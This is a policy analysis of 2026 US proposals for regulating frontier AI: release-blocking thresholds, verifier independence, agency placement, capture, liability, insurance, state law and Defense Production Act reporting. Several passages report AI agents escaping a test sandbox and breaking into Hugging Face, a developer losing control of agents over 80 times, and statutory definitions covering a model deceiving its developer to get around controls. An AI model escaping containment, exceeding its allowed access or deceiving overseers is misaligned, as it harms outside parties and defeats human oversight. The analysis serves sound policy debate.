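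But developers are the verifiers' customers, which raises the same worry as with the auditors under the September accord. Anthropic's draft does the least to address it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act reduces the risk by having Commerce license and oversee verifiers. That only helps if Commerce employs people who can recognise a lax test, so private verification reduces the government's need for expertise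 less than it first appears to.

#### How dangerous is dangerous enough

The proposals differ most on what officials must show before they can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how its order would harm the developer, users and the public.

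Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone planning to try. Releasing the model could give millions of people that capability, yet a judge could reasonably say that no attack is imminent. The same difficulty could arise under the July FRONTIER Act, which by the foundation's account lets Commerce intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that act, however, officials could act first and defend the order afterwards.

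The SAFE AI Act sets a lower bar for blocking releases. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency authority would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Officials could use the release power on the pathogen model without waiting for an attacker. They could also use it on a model whose danger was speculative, and the developer would have fewer grounds to challenge the decision in court.

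Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, because in 2026 the government designated it a supply-chain risk and restricted its models without much explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears that the government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill objected to its high bar, its preemption of state law, and the lack of any power for Commerce to update the standards. Together, these would mean that only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim did think the provisions on security and automated AI research were good. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and its head of federal affairs called the preemption wording "not precise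 enough".

A power to block release does little about a model that the developer is already using internally. The SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly by having evaluators test models before internal deployment. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, limit the computing power and other inputs used to develop them, and require meaningful human oversight of that development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. OpenAI's blueprint would only have outside assessors periodically review internal deployment and report to CAISI, although it describes self-improving AI as possibly the defining safety problem of the coming decade.

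### Inside the Commerce Department or outside it

All three bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, alongside CAISI and BIS, rather than in a separate agency. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary. The bills would therefore create new powers and a new office within an existing institution, which is closer to the administration's preference for existing agencies than either side's slogans suggest.

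This arrangement has practical advantages. CAISI already has testing agreements with the leading developers, and BIS knows how to run a licensing system. The Commerce Department can also lend a new office lawyers, security staff and secure rooms until it gets its own. But a small office has to compete for attention in a department that also promotes exports and forecasts the weather. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticised the July bill for doing too little to set up the office that the rest of the law depends on.

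Rasser would build a separate agency around CAISI's staff. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, have outside experts check its work, and publish written findings. If there were a credible and acute threat, it could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and then order a temporary fix. Independent experts would check the evidence, and the agency would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and courts could review the result.

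Rasser argues that seventy-two hours would be enough, even though developers spend months probing their own frontier models, because the agency would be checking one specific claim, such as Amazon's finding in June, against test results it already held from the earlier review. This is convincing for a flaw in a model the agency has seen. The check would not work for a model that a developer had kept to itself, or for a danger that the earlier tests had not covered.

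Rasser also thinks a scheduled review would cost companies less than sudden shutdowns do. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, told a court that losing access in June was threatening its survival. Developers already test models before release, so much of the 30-day review would overlap with that work, and they could plan for the rest. Rasser compares the review to FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal buyers. A company that passes FedRAMP can show the same approval to many agencies, and a developer might likewise use an American review to win customers abroad.

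Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A separate department would have more staff and standing than an office in Commerce but no more independence, because a president can dismiss any Cabinet secretary.

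### The 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, most of its duties would begin in autumn 2028, after developers had released several more generations of models. The July version of FRONTIER gave the under secretary 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules, a short deadline for an agency that does not exist yet.

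A deadline in a statute does not guarantee that the rules will be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count. The FRONTIER Act itself defines a critical safety incident to include the theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Writing the definition into the statute avoids some of the delay, although "loss of control" will still need interpreting.

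The reply to the complaint about SAFE is that the Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. This would cover the worst cases, but for the first 18 months the secretary would use that power without the embedded evaluators who are supposed to inform it. Officials would depend on voluntary testing and tips from rival companies, much as they did in June. Congress could shorten this period by starting the duty to report and the access for evaluators first and leaving the standards until later, since neither reporting nor access requires first deciding what a safe model is.

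### Capture by industry

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Critics of Rasser's plan fear that this would gradually happen to an agency that accredits private evaluators, even as it appeared to provide oversight. He answers that the June shutdown was already a case of capture. A competitor's private report to a Cabinet secretary prompted the shutdown, officials made the decision behind closed doors, and nobody published a record. He writes that outcomes in such a system depend on which chief executives can phone which secretaries.

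His proposed safeguards include staggered terms for the agency's leaders, a waiting period before they can take industry jobs, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of fees from developers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would review the agency's work, and the agency would close unless Congress renewed it.

Rasser goes too far in claiming that the risk of capture under such an agency is strictly lower than under present arrangements. When officials improvise, a company has to win their favour each time, but once it gains influence over a permanent agency, it can benefit for years. A statute does make capture easier to see. If the agency has to publish its findings, a rival or a journalist can ask why it treated two similar models differently.

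Developers can also influence the law before any agency exists. OpenAI's blueprint gives the government no power to block the company's models, and Anthropic's draft makes it hard for the government to block Anthropic's. This matters even if both companies are acting in good faith, because Congress has few other sources of detailed advice about frontier models. That is an argument for funding government testers even if lawmakers cannot agree on what powers to give them.

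### Whether Congress can shield a regulator from the president

A president might press a regulator to block models from a developer the president dislikes, or to approve every model in order to win a race with China. The three bills before Congress would do little to prevent this. The president can dismiss the Commerce secretary for any reason, and the SAFE AI Act would give its emergency power to the same office that sent the June letter to Anthropic.

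Rasser's proposal of fixed terms for the agency's leaders raises a constitutional question, because presidents can normally dismiss the people who run executive agencies. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed an exception for the FTC, whose members can by statute be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court refused to extend that protection to an agency with a single director. The leaders of an AI regulator would therefore have little chance of protection unless they served on a commission of several members.

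The exception was at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without citing any of the statute's grounds for removal. His lawyers argued that the Constitution lets a president remove officials who wield executive power, while Slaughter relied on the 1935 precedent. In September 2025 the Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and heard arguments that December.

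Under the president's theory, a new president could dismiss every member of an AI commission on the first day, even if their terms were staggered. Under Slaughter's theory, Congress could legally protect the members from dismissal, but they could still be kept out of office during a court case. Slaughter herself spent months out of office while the courts considered hers, and a developer can train and release a new model in that time.

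Other safeguards would still apply if a president replaced the head of the agency. The replacement would have to meet the deadlines in the statute, produce evidence and defend the decision in court. These rules would have helped Anthropic in June. They protect developers from unjustified orders much better than they protect the public from a regulator that never issues orders, because courts rarely let outsiders sue an agency for failing to enforce the law. If a president told the regulator to leave a dangerous model alone, the states would be the main check, but only if Congress had left their laws in place. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" partly for this reason, since states could adopt stronger protections. Anthropic's October draft would have removed that check by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

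## The case against federal control of AI releases

Some people, many of them at free-market think tanks, think that no federal official should decide which models developers may release, whether that official works at a new agency, the Commerce Department or the NSA. They accept that frontier models can be dangerous, and several support voluntary government testing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Politico that American technology law is "more ex-post and responsive in character", meaning that it punishes harm after it happens instead of requiring companies to get permission first.

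### Whether officials can judge a model

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that approving models is harder than approving drugs. A trial can estimate how often a drug harms patients because the drug's chemistry is fixed, but a language model's behaviour depends on what people ask of it, and they can ask almost anything. Lyons notes that even with full access to their models, developers still cannot stop them from stating falsehoods as fact. He doubts officials could do better and thinks a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. The government is also short of specialists. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government.

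This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against testing it for a specific danger. An official who watches a model break into a copy of a hospital's network learns something important without having to predict everything else the model might do. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist who opposes mandatory approval, acknowledged to Politico that officials also have intelligence on foreign adversaries that companies may lack.

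Lyons would trust developers to police themselves, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. But self-policing can fail because of the same uncertainty that makes regulators fail. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

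### What defenders lose

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair them. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, points out that attackers already exploit insecure code without advanced AI. He would put the effort into fixing that code, and defenders need good models to do it. He also fears long delays, since safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Most current AI proposals allow about 30 days, so the comparison matters only if reviewers miss their deadlines.

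The R Street Institute applies the argument to the June export order against Anthropic. The company says the finding behind the order amounted to asking a model to read code and fix its flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. A security researcher who reviewed the finding said the government had "scored an own goal".

Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), adds that each new model seems only somewhat better than the last at finding flaws, so reviewing every release may prevent little harm. If he is right, defenders also lose little by waiting a month for a new model, because the previous one is nearly as good.

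Staged release avoids much of the problem, and Lyons himself praises Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so his objection is to the government choosing the stages. Defenders who are not on the list still have to wait. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Politico that waiting also lengthens the time when a company has an advanced model that outside experts cannot examine.

### Favouritism

Castro argues that once a release needs the government's permission, technical decisions become political. In May he asked readers to imagine how Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department would have gone if officials could also have delayed the company's commercial models. A month later, the Commerce Department's export order took two of those models offline. R Street noted that the same method of bypassing the safeguards also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not restrict. There may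 be an innocent explanation, such as Anthropic's newer models being more dangerous once their safeguards are bypassed. But the government published no reasoning, so nobody outside it can check whether the different treatment was justified.

Favouritism could also involve bargaining. Loesel (2026) warns in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that an administration with the power to approve models can extract concessions from their developers. Stout thinks a future government could use a security review to pressure developers over lawful content. Thierer sees a constitutional problem because the First Amendment generally forbids the government from requiring permission to speak, and some model output may count as speech.

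Lyons adds that licensing can favour large developers over start-ups, and says economists were less surprised than most people when OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

Two writers who share these worries want Congress to act. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) says the present arrangement may be worse than an "FDA for AI" and warns that it invites "subjective cronyism". He dislikes drug-style approval, but says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least has to give technical reasons and follow an established process. He wants a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, would give a developer written notice, time to fix the problem and a right of appeal.

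Londoño and Maldonado end up fairly close to Rasser, who wants a new agency but would require it to prove its case. Their position is more consistent than opposing any new law, since without one officials would keep the discretion they already have under export law.

### Foreign and openly published models

Castro expects other countries to keep building frontier models and publishing some of the weights, so American rules would burden American companies without keeping the capabilities from determined criminals. According to Lawfare, David Sacks reportedly made a similar case to Trump a few hours before the cancelled signing in May. Maldonado says the June shutdown helped Chinese developers that publish their weights, because customers abroad learned that Washington could cut off an American model without warning but could not recall a Chinese one.

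The value of restricting an American model depends on how far behind foreign models are. A restriction achieves very little if anyone can already download an equally capable model, but if the nearest equivalent is six months away, a month's delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. Maldonado sensibly suggests that before restricting an American model, officials should show that the capability is not already available elsewhere.

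She also points out that the useful time to intervene on an open-weight model is before its weights are published. This is a reason to have some control over such releases. Foreign competition is also irrelevant to accidents inside an American company. OpenAI's agents would have broken into Hugging Face regardless of what Chinese developers had published.

### Enforcement after harm: California's suit against OpenAI

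The main alternative to approval is general law, such as the rules against fraud and unfair business practices that apply to every company. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce these rules, usually after something has gone wrong.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports two legal grounds. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while testing dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed. He also calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public. Neither claim requires an injured customer, so this kind of law can cover internal deployment. Florida's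 June suit was more conventional because its attorney general alleged harm to ChatGPT's users.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At one violation per incident, the penalties would total roughly $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but an order to change how the company tests models would probably matter more than the fine. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that California is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found.

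The suit also shows how little an enforcer may know. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. California at least knew about the break-in, but no attorney general will investigate if a developer's agents escape and nobody outside finds out.

Enforcement is slow, too. Several states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California sued almost three months after that, and a trial may be years away. But by late August, Insurance Journal reported, OpenAI had already said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems. Bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits presumably helped, which is good evidence for Lyons's view that developers have reasons to police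 themselves. However, this was a harm that OpenAI could survive and learn from. If an escaped agent had caused thousands of deaths, a change of practice a month later would not have helped the victims.

### Liability in court

Victims can also sue for themselves. They usually claim negligence, meaning that a company's failure to take reasonable care injured someone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over frontier models. Product liability generally requires that a company sold or distributed something, but negligence also covers harm from a model that escapes during internal use or from weights that a developer failed to guard, so the victim need not be a customer.

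Negligence law rarely compensates people who lose only money, as many victims of hacking do. Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend it to cases where a model does something that would be a serious crime or wrong if a person did it. He would also let a victim reach a jury by proving that the model clearly malfunctioned, without first finding an expert to explain what the developer did wrong.

Liability is less effective at deterring very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion if the developer releases the model carefully and $5 trillion if it chooses the more profitable way. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer,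 so it has no financial reason to choose the careful release. Under a negligence rule, it might owe nothing if it had taken care. This is a problem for the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A court could use them after a small accident that might easily have been a huge one. In a suit over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI might have to pay for the risk that its agents would enter a power company's network instead. This would make developers pay for dangerous behaviour while they still have money. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which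 is far too little to reflect a small chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The approach also works only if a small accident happens before the disaster.

Liability can even discourage developers from looking for dangers, since what they find may help someone sue them. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures counter this by imposing extra damages on developers that cause harm without having hired independent investigators, and possibly by making their directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he argued that courts were the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks that they are appearing and that regulation before harm occurs is "urgently required". His change of mind is significant because he still thinks negligence law is better suited to AI than most legal scholars do.

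### Insurance

An insurer that would have to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to inspect the developer first. It could refuse cover until the company guarded its weights properly or limited what its agents could reach during tests. Insurance could also help with internal deployment, because a policy can cover accidents inside the company as easily as accidents after release. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all work for or advise an AI insurance firm, compare such insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin organised in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more recent precedent, in which worried cyber insurers helped make it standard for companies to require more than a password to log in.

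Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argued in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. Insurers have also begun to pull back from covering AI, and none could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Congress could get around this by requiring developers to buy a fixed amount of cover and having the government pay for losses above it. The insurer would lose the full amount of its cover in any catastrophe, so it would still have a reason to inspect. But taxpayers would carry most of the risk, and Congress would have to pass the kind of law that many opponents of federal control hope to avoid.

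### Private audits and standards

*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on LessWrong, describes a proposal by Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and in return nobody could sue a certified developer over its customers' misuse of a model. *Where We Are Headed Part II*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that companies would remain liable for their own misconduct. A hospital could not sue the developer if a criminal used a certified model to attack it, but could sue if the developer's own agents escaped and attacked it.

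Ball's plan therefore leaves internal deployment to ordinary liability. For a catastrophe caused by a customer, it removes the threat of lawsuits and relies on the certifier. That may be a reasonable exchange, since no lawsuit could compensate the victims of such a catastrophe and an audit at least happens beforehand. But the oversight is voluntary and the inspectors compete for clients, both of which are familiar weaknesses.

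Some opponents of federal control distrust even this much government involvement. The Cato Institute warns that voluntary standards can become mandatory in practice once government buyers or courts expect companies to follow them. Lyons would let standards grow out of lawsuits, as companies learn which designs cause injuries. He admits this is slower and messier than licensing, and it cannot produce a standard for a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

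### State law

Opponents of federal control disagree about how much states should regulate AI. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* presents Trump's December 2025 order as a way to limit the damage from 50 conflicting sets of rules. The International Center for Law & Economics wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train models but leave general consumer protection laws in place. California's suit could probably continue under that plan, although OpenAI might argue that a court order about its testing is a rule about training models. Frazier is more supportive of state experiments and thinks federal officials could have learned from them.

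California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, did little about the Hugging Face break-in. It requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) noted that the law also caps penalties at $1 million, which would hardly matter to a developer facing a catastrophe.

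The state could close the reporting gap with an amendment requiring reports of escapes during testing. Most of the objections to federal control would not apply to this requirement, because it would not let any official block a release. Insurers could use the reports to set prices, and attorneys general would no longer depend on victims to notice attacks.

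## Whether existing law can make developers disclose what they are building

The president can already use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require reports from frontier developers, and in 2024 the Biden administration used it to ask them about their largest models. Lawyers still disagree about how much the Act allows, and most of it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

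### The Defense Production Act and section 705

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help industry meet the demands of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president offer loans, grants and purchase commitments to companies that expand production. Title VII defines terms and grants various other powers, including the power to obtain information from businesses.

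Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports from any person, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Before using it, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and check that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

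Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials can publish its information only if the president decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally uses section 705 to survey industries that supply the military. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Defense Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back industrial 3D printing, Newsroom America reported. Such surveys ask many companies about a production problem they share.

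### The reporting duty of 2024

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until late January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing very large models or planned to. Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected those runs from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they guarded them
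- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

The order also required reports from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster, a group of linked machines that can train a model together. BIS began with a pilot survey.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports regular. A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. BIS would then have sent it questions on the subjects in the executive order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Winter and Bullock describe the rule as one email every few months, but that covers only the first step. Answering the questions would have been most of the work, though BIS expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

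Owners of clusters would also have had to report if their machines could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at a common level of precision. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Training runs often achieve about 40 percent of full speed, so a month is more realistic. Reports on clusters would have given BIS a way to check developers' answers, since a company hiding a large training run would still have needed a cluster to run it on.

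BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and it never did. But the revocation did not change section 705, so a president could order similar reports again without a new law. Executive Order 14409 would not prevent this, because its disclaimer covers licensing and similar approvals, not a duty to report.

### What a compute threshold catches

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training data. A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Running the text through the model accounts for two of the six operations, and working out how to adjust the weights accounts for the other four. This gives a simple estimate:

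training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer planning to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would have to report to BIS, because training would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the reporting threshold, so the developer would not have to report it.

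Developers can apply this test before training begins, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek's low-cost base model, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold, so an American company could have built the same model without telling BIS.

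A threshold can also miss training that happens in stages. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations on initial training and the same again on teaching the model to reason and use tools, the total is above 10²⁶, but neither stage is. California's frontier AI law counts later training towards the total. This doesn't help with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with far less compute.

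Specialised models are another gap. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. BIS left the lower threshold out of its proposed rule.

BIS could have fixed some of these problems by updating the rule as the technology changed. It could also have asked for reports on any model that reached a stated score on a test of dangerous capabilities, whatever its size. But a developer learns a model's score only after training it, so BIS would still have needed the compute threshold to get early warning.

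### Whether a production law can support regular reports

Supporters of the 2024 rule can point to the wording of section 705, which lets the president require "such reports" as he finds necessary or appropriate "in his discretion", and do so by regulation. This wording suggests that Congress expected more than occasional questionnaires. BIS argued that the military and its suppliers increasingly depend on advanced models, so the government needs to know who is building them, whether they work reliably and whether a foreign power could steal them. On this view, asking about a model is much like asking about the supply of a missile component.

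Opponents reply that the DPA is about production. Section 705 covers information needed for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, and the rest of the Act mostly helps the government obtain goods. The government learns little about industrial capacity from a developer's test of whether its chatbot will help an amateur make a poison. Opponents can also point to the word "studies" in the 2003 sentence, since a study normally has an end. In their view, a permanent duty to report on safety is regulation, which Congress has not authorised.

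The government reads the DPA very broadly in other areas. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration put $42 million of DPA money towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, on the grounds that gas supplies are critical to defence. In a Cato Institute essay, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". If a civilian pipeline counts as national defence, a model that can break into military networks surely does too.

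However, the pipeline is weak evidence of what a court would accept. Companies rarely sue to stop the government from giving them money, so judges have had few chances to consider the broad reading. A developer that objected to a reporting rule would have a reason to sue, and since the end of *Chevron* deference the court would decide for itself what section 705 means. The government's best argument would rest on the phrase "in his discretion", because judges must still respect discretion that Congress explicitly grants. But that discretion concerns which information the president needs to administer the Act, and it doesn't obviously let him decide what the Act is for.

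The rule is therefore easier to justify for some questions than for others. Questions about training runs, computing clusters and the security of weights bear on whether the country has the AI industry it needs for defence and can protect it from theft. Questions about red-team results are harder to justify, at least when the results concern ordinary customers misusing a model. A president who wanted to lower the legal risk could send a new survey every year, with a new statement of its purpose, instead of creating a permanent duty to report. BIS would get most of the same information, but it might miss a model that a developer trained and deployed between surveys.

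### The expiry date

Congress has always made most of the DPA temporary. The Congressional Research Service counted at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the more recent in October and November 2025. After that lapse Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September.

Congress extended it again before the September deadline. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changed the expiration date from "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026". The president signed the law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), so there was no lapse.

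As of early December, Congress had not extended the DPA beyond 11 December, when most federal funding also runs out. Lawmakers were discussing another stopgap funding law lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). They could extend the DPA in the same law, as they did in September.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of mid-August it had no Senate counterpart. The bill would limit the use of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Congress could also use it to settle the dispute over section 705 by stating whether the president may require regular reports from AI developers.

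If the Act does lapse, the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* lists four sections that survive:

- a limit on using the Act to control wages and prices
- protection from liability for companies that obey orders under the Act
- the rules for voluntary agreements between companies and the government
- the power to review foreign takeovers of American companies.

Everything else in the three titles ends, including Title I orders and Title III subsidies. Section 705 is not on the list of exceptions, so it appears to end too, but its own text lets the president demand information "for a period of two years" after the Act stops being in effect. The government could argue that those words would be pointless if the power ended with the rest of the Act. A developer could answer that Congress rewrote the termination clause in 2009, named the exceptions, and left section 705 out. The government's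 case is reasonable, but a developer that wanted to delay answering would still have plausible grounds to go to court.

The Act allows companies to be prosecuted after expiry for offences they committed before it. Expiry is a larger problem for planning, because a reporting scheme based on section 705 would have faced four different expiry dates between September 2025 and December 2026.

Another law, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, is a partial substitute. It gives the president almost the same power to demand reports and has no expiry date. It applies to the administration of certain chapters of military law, mainly those on the defence industrial base. Its definition of national defence covers military production, atomic energy and space, but leaves out homeland security and critical infrastructure, which the DPA includes. Officials could probably use it to ask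 about models the military buys or might buy. Questions about the risk a model poses to hospitals would be harder to justify under it.

### Orders, subpoenas and voluntary disclosure

The government has other ways to find out what developers are building. These methods differ in what information they can obtain, how quickly they can obtain it, and what happens if the company resists.

| Method | What it can obtain | How fast | Main weakness |
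|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the DPA | Reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony related to national defence | About a month for a survey; several months to make a rule | Doubts about regular reports; frequent expiry dates |
| FTC order | Written answers and documents about a company's business and practices | Often about 45 days | Court challenges can take years |
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and sworn testimony on a subject Congress could legislate about | Weeks if the company cooperates | Enforcement is slow, and the information may become public |
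| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the developer agrees to share, including access to the model | The same day, if the developer wishes | The developer decides what to leave out |

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file "annual or special reports" under section 6(b) of its founding statute, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it gave Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to answer questions about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report about a year later. The commission could ask the same companies about training runs or the security of their model weights. An agency normally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to ask ten or more companies the same questions, but there are few enough frontier developers that the commission could stay under that limit.

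The word "annual" gives the FTC a clearer basis for regular reports than the DPA gives BIS. The commission used this authority in the 1970s, when it ordered several hundred large manufacturers to report their profits for each line of business every year. Many of them sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the orders in 1978, about three years after the commission issued the main set. The precedent would help the FTC if a frontier developer refused to report, but the developer would release several models during even a one-year delay.

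The commission's chairman became one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force in October. If the commission had sent orders to developers then, it could have had answers by December, in time for the task force's report.

Congressional committees can ask about almost anything that might lead to legislation, and they can question employees under oath. They don't need the president's agreement to investigate. The new Democratic majorities will control the committees' subpoenas from January 2027. A company worried about its trade secrets may dislike a subpoena more than a BIS survey, because a committee can publish what it receives.

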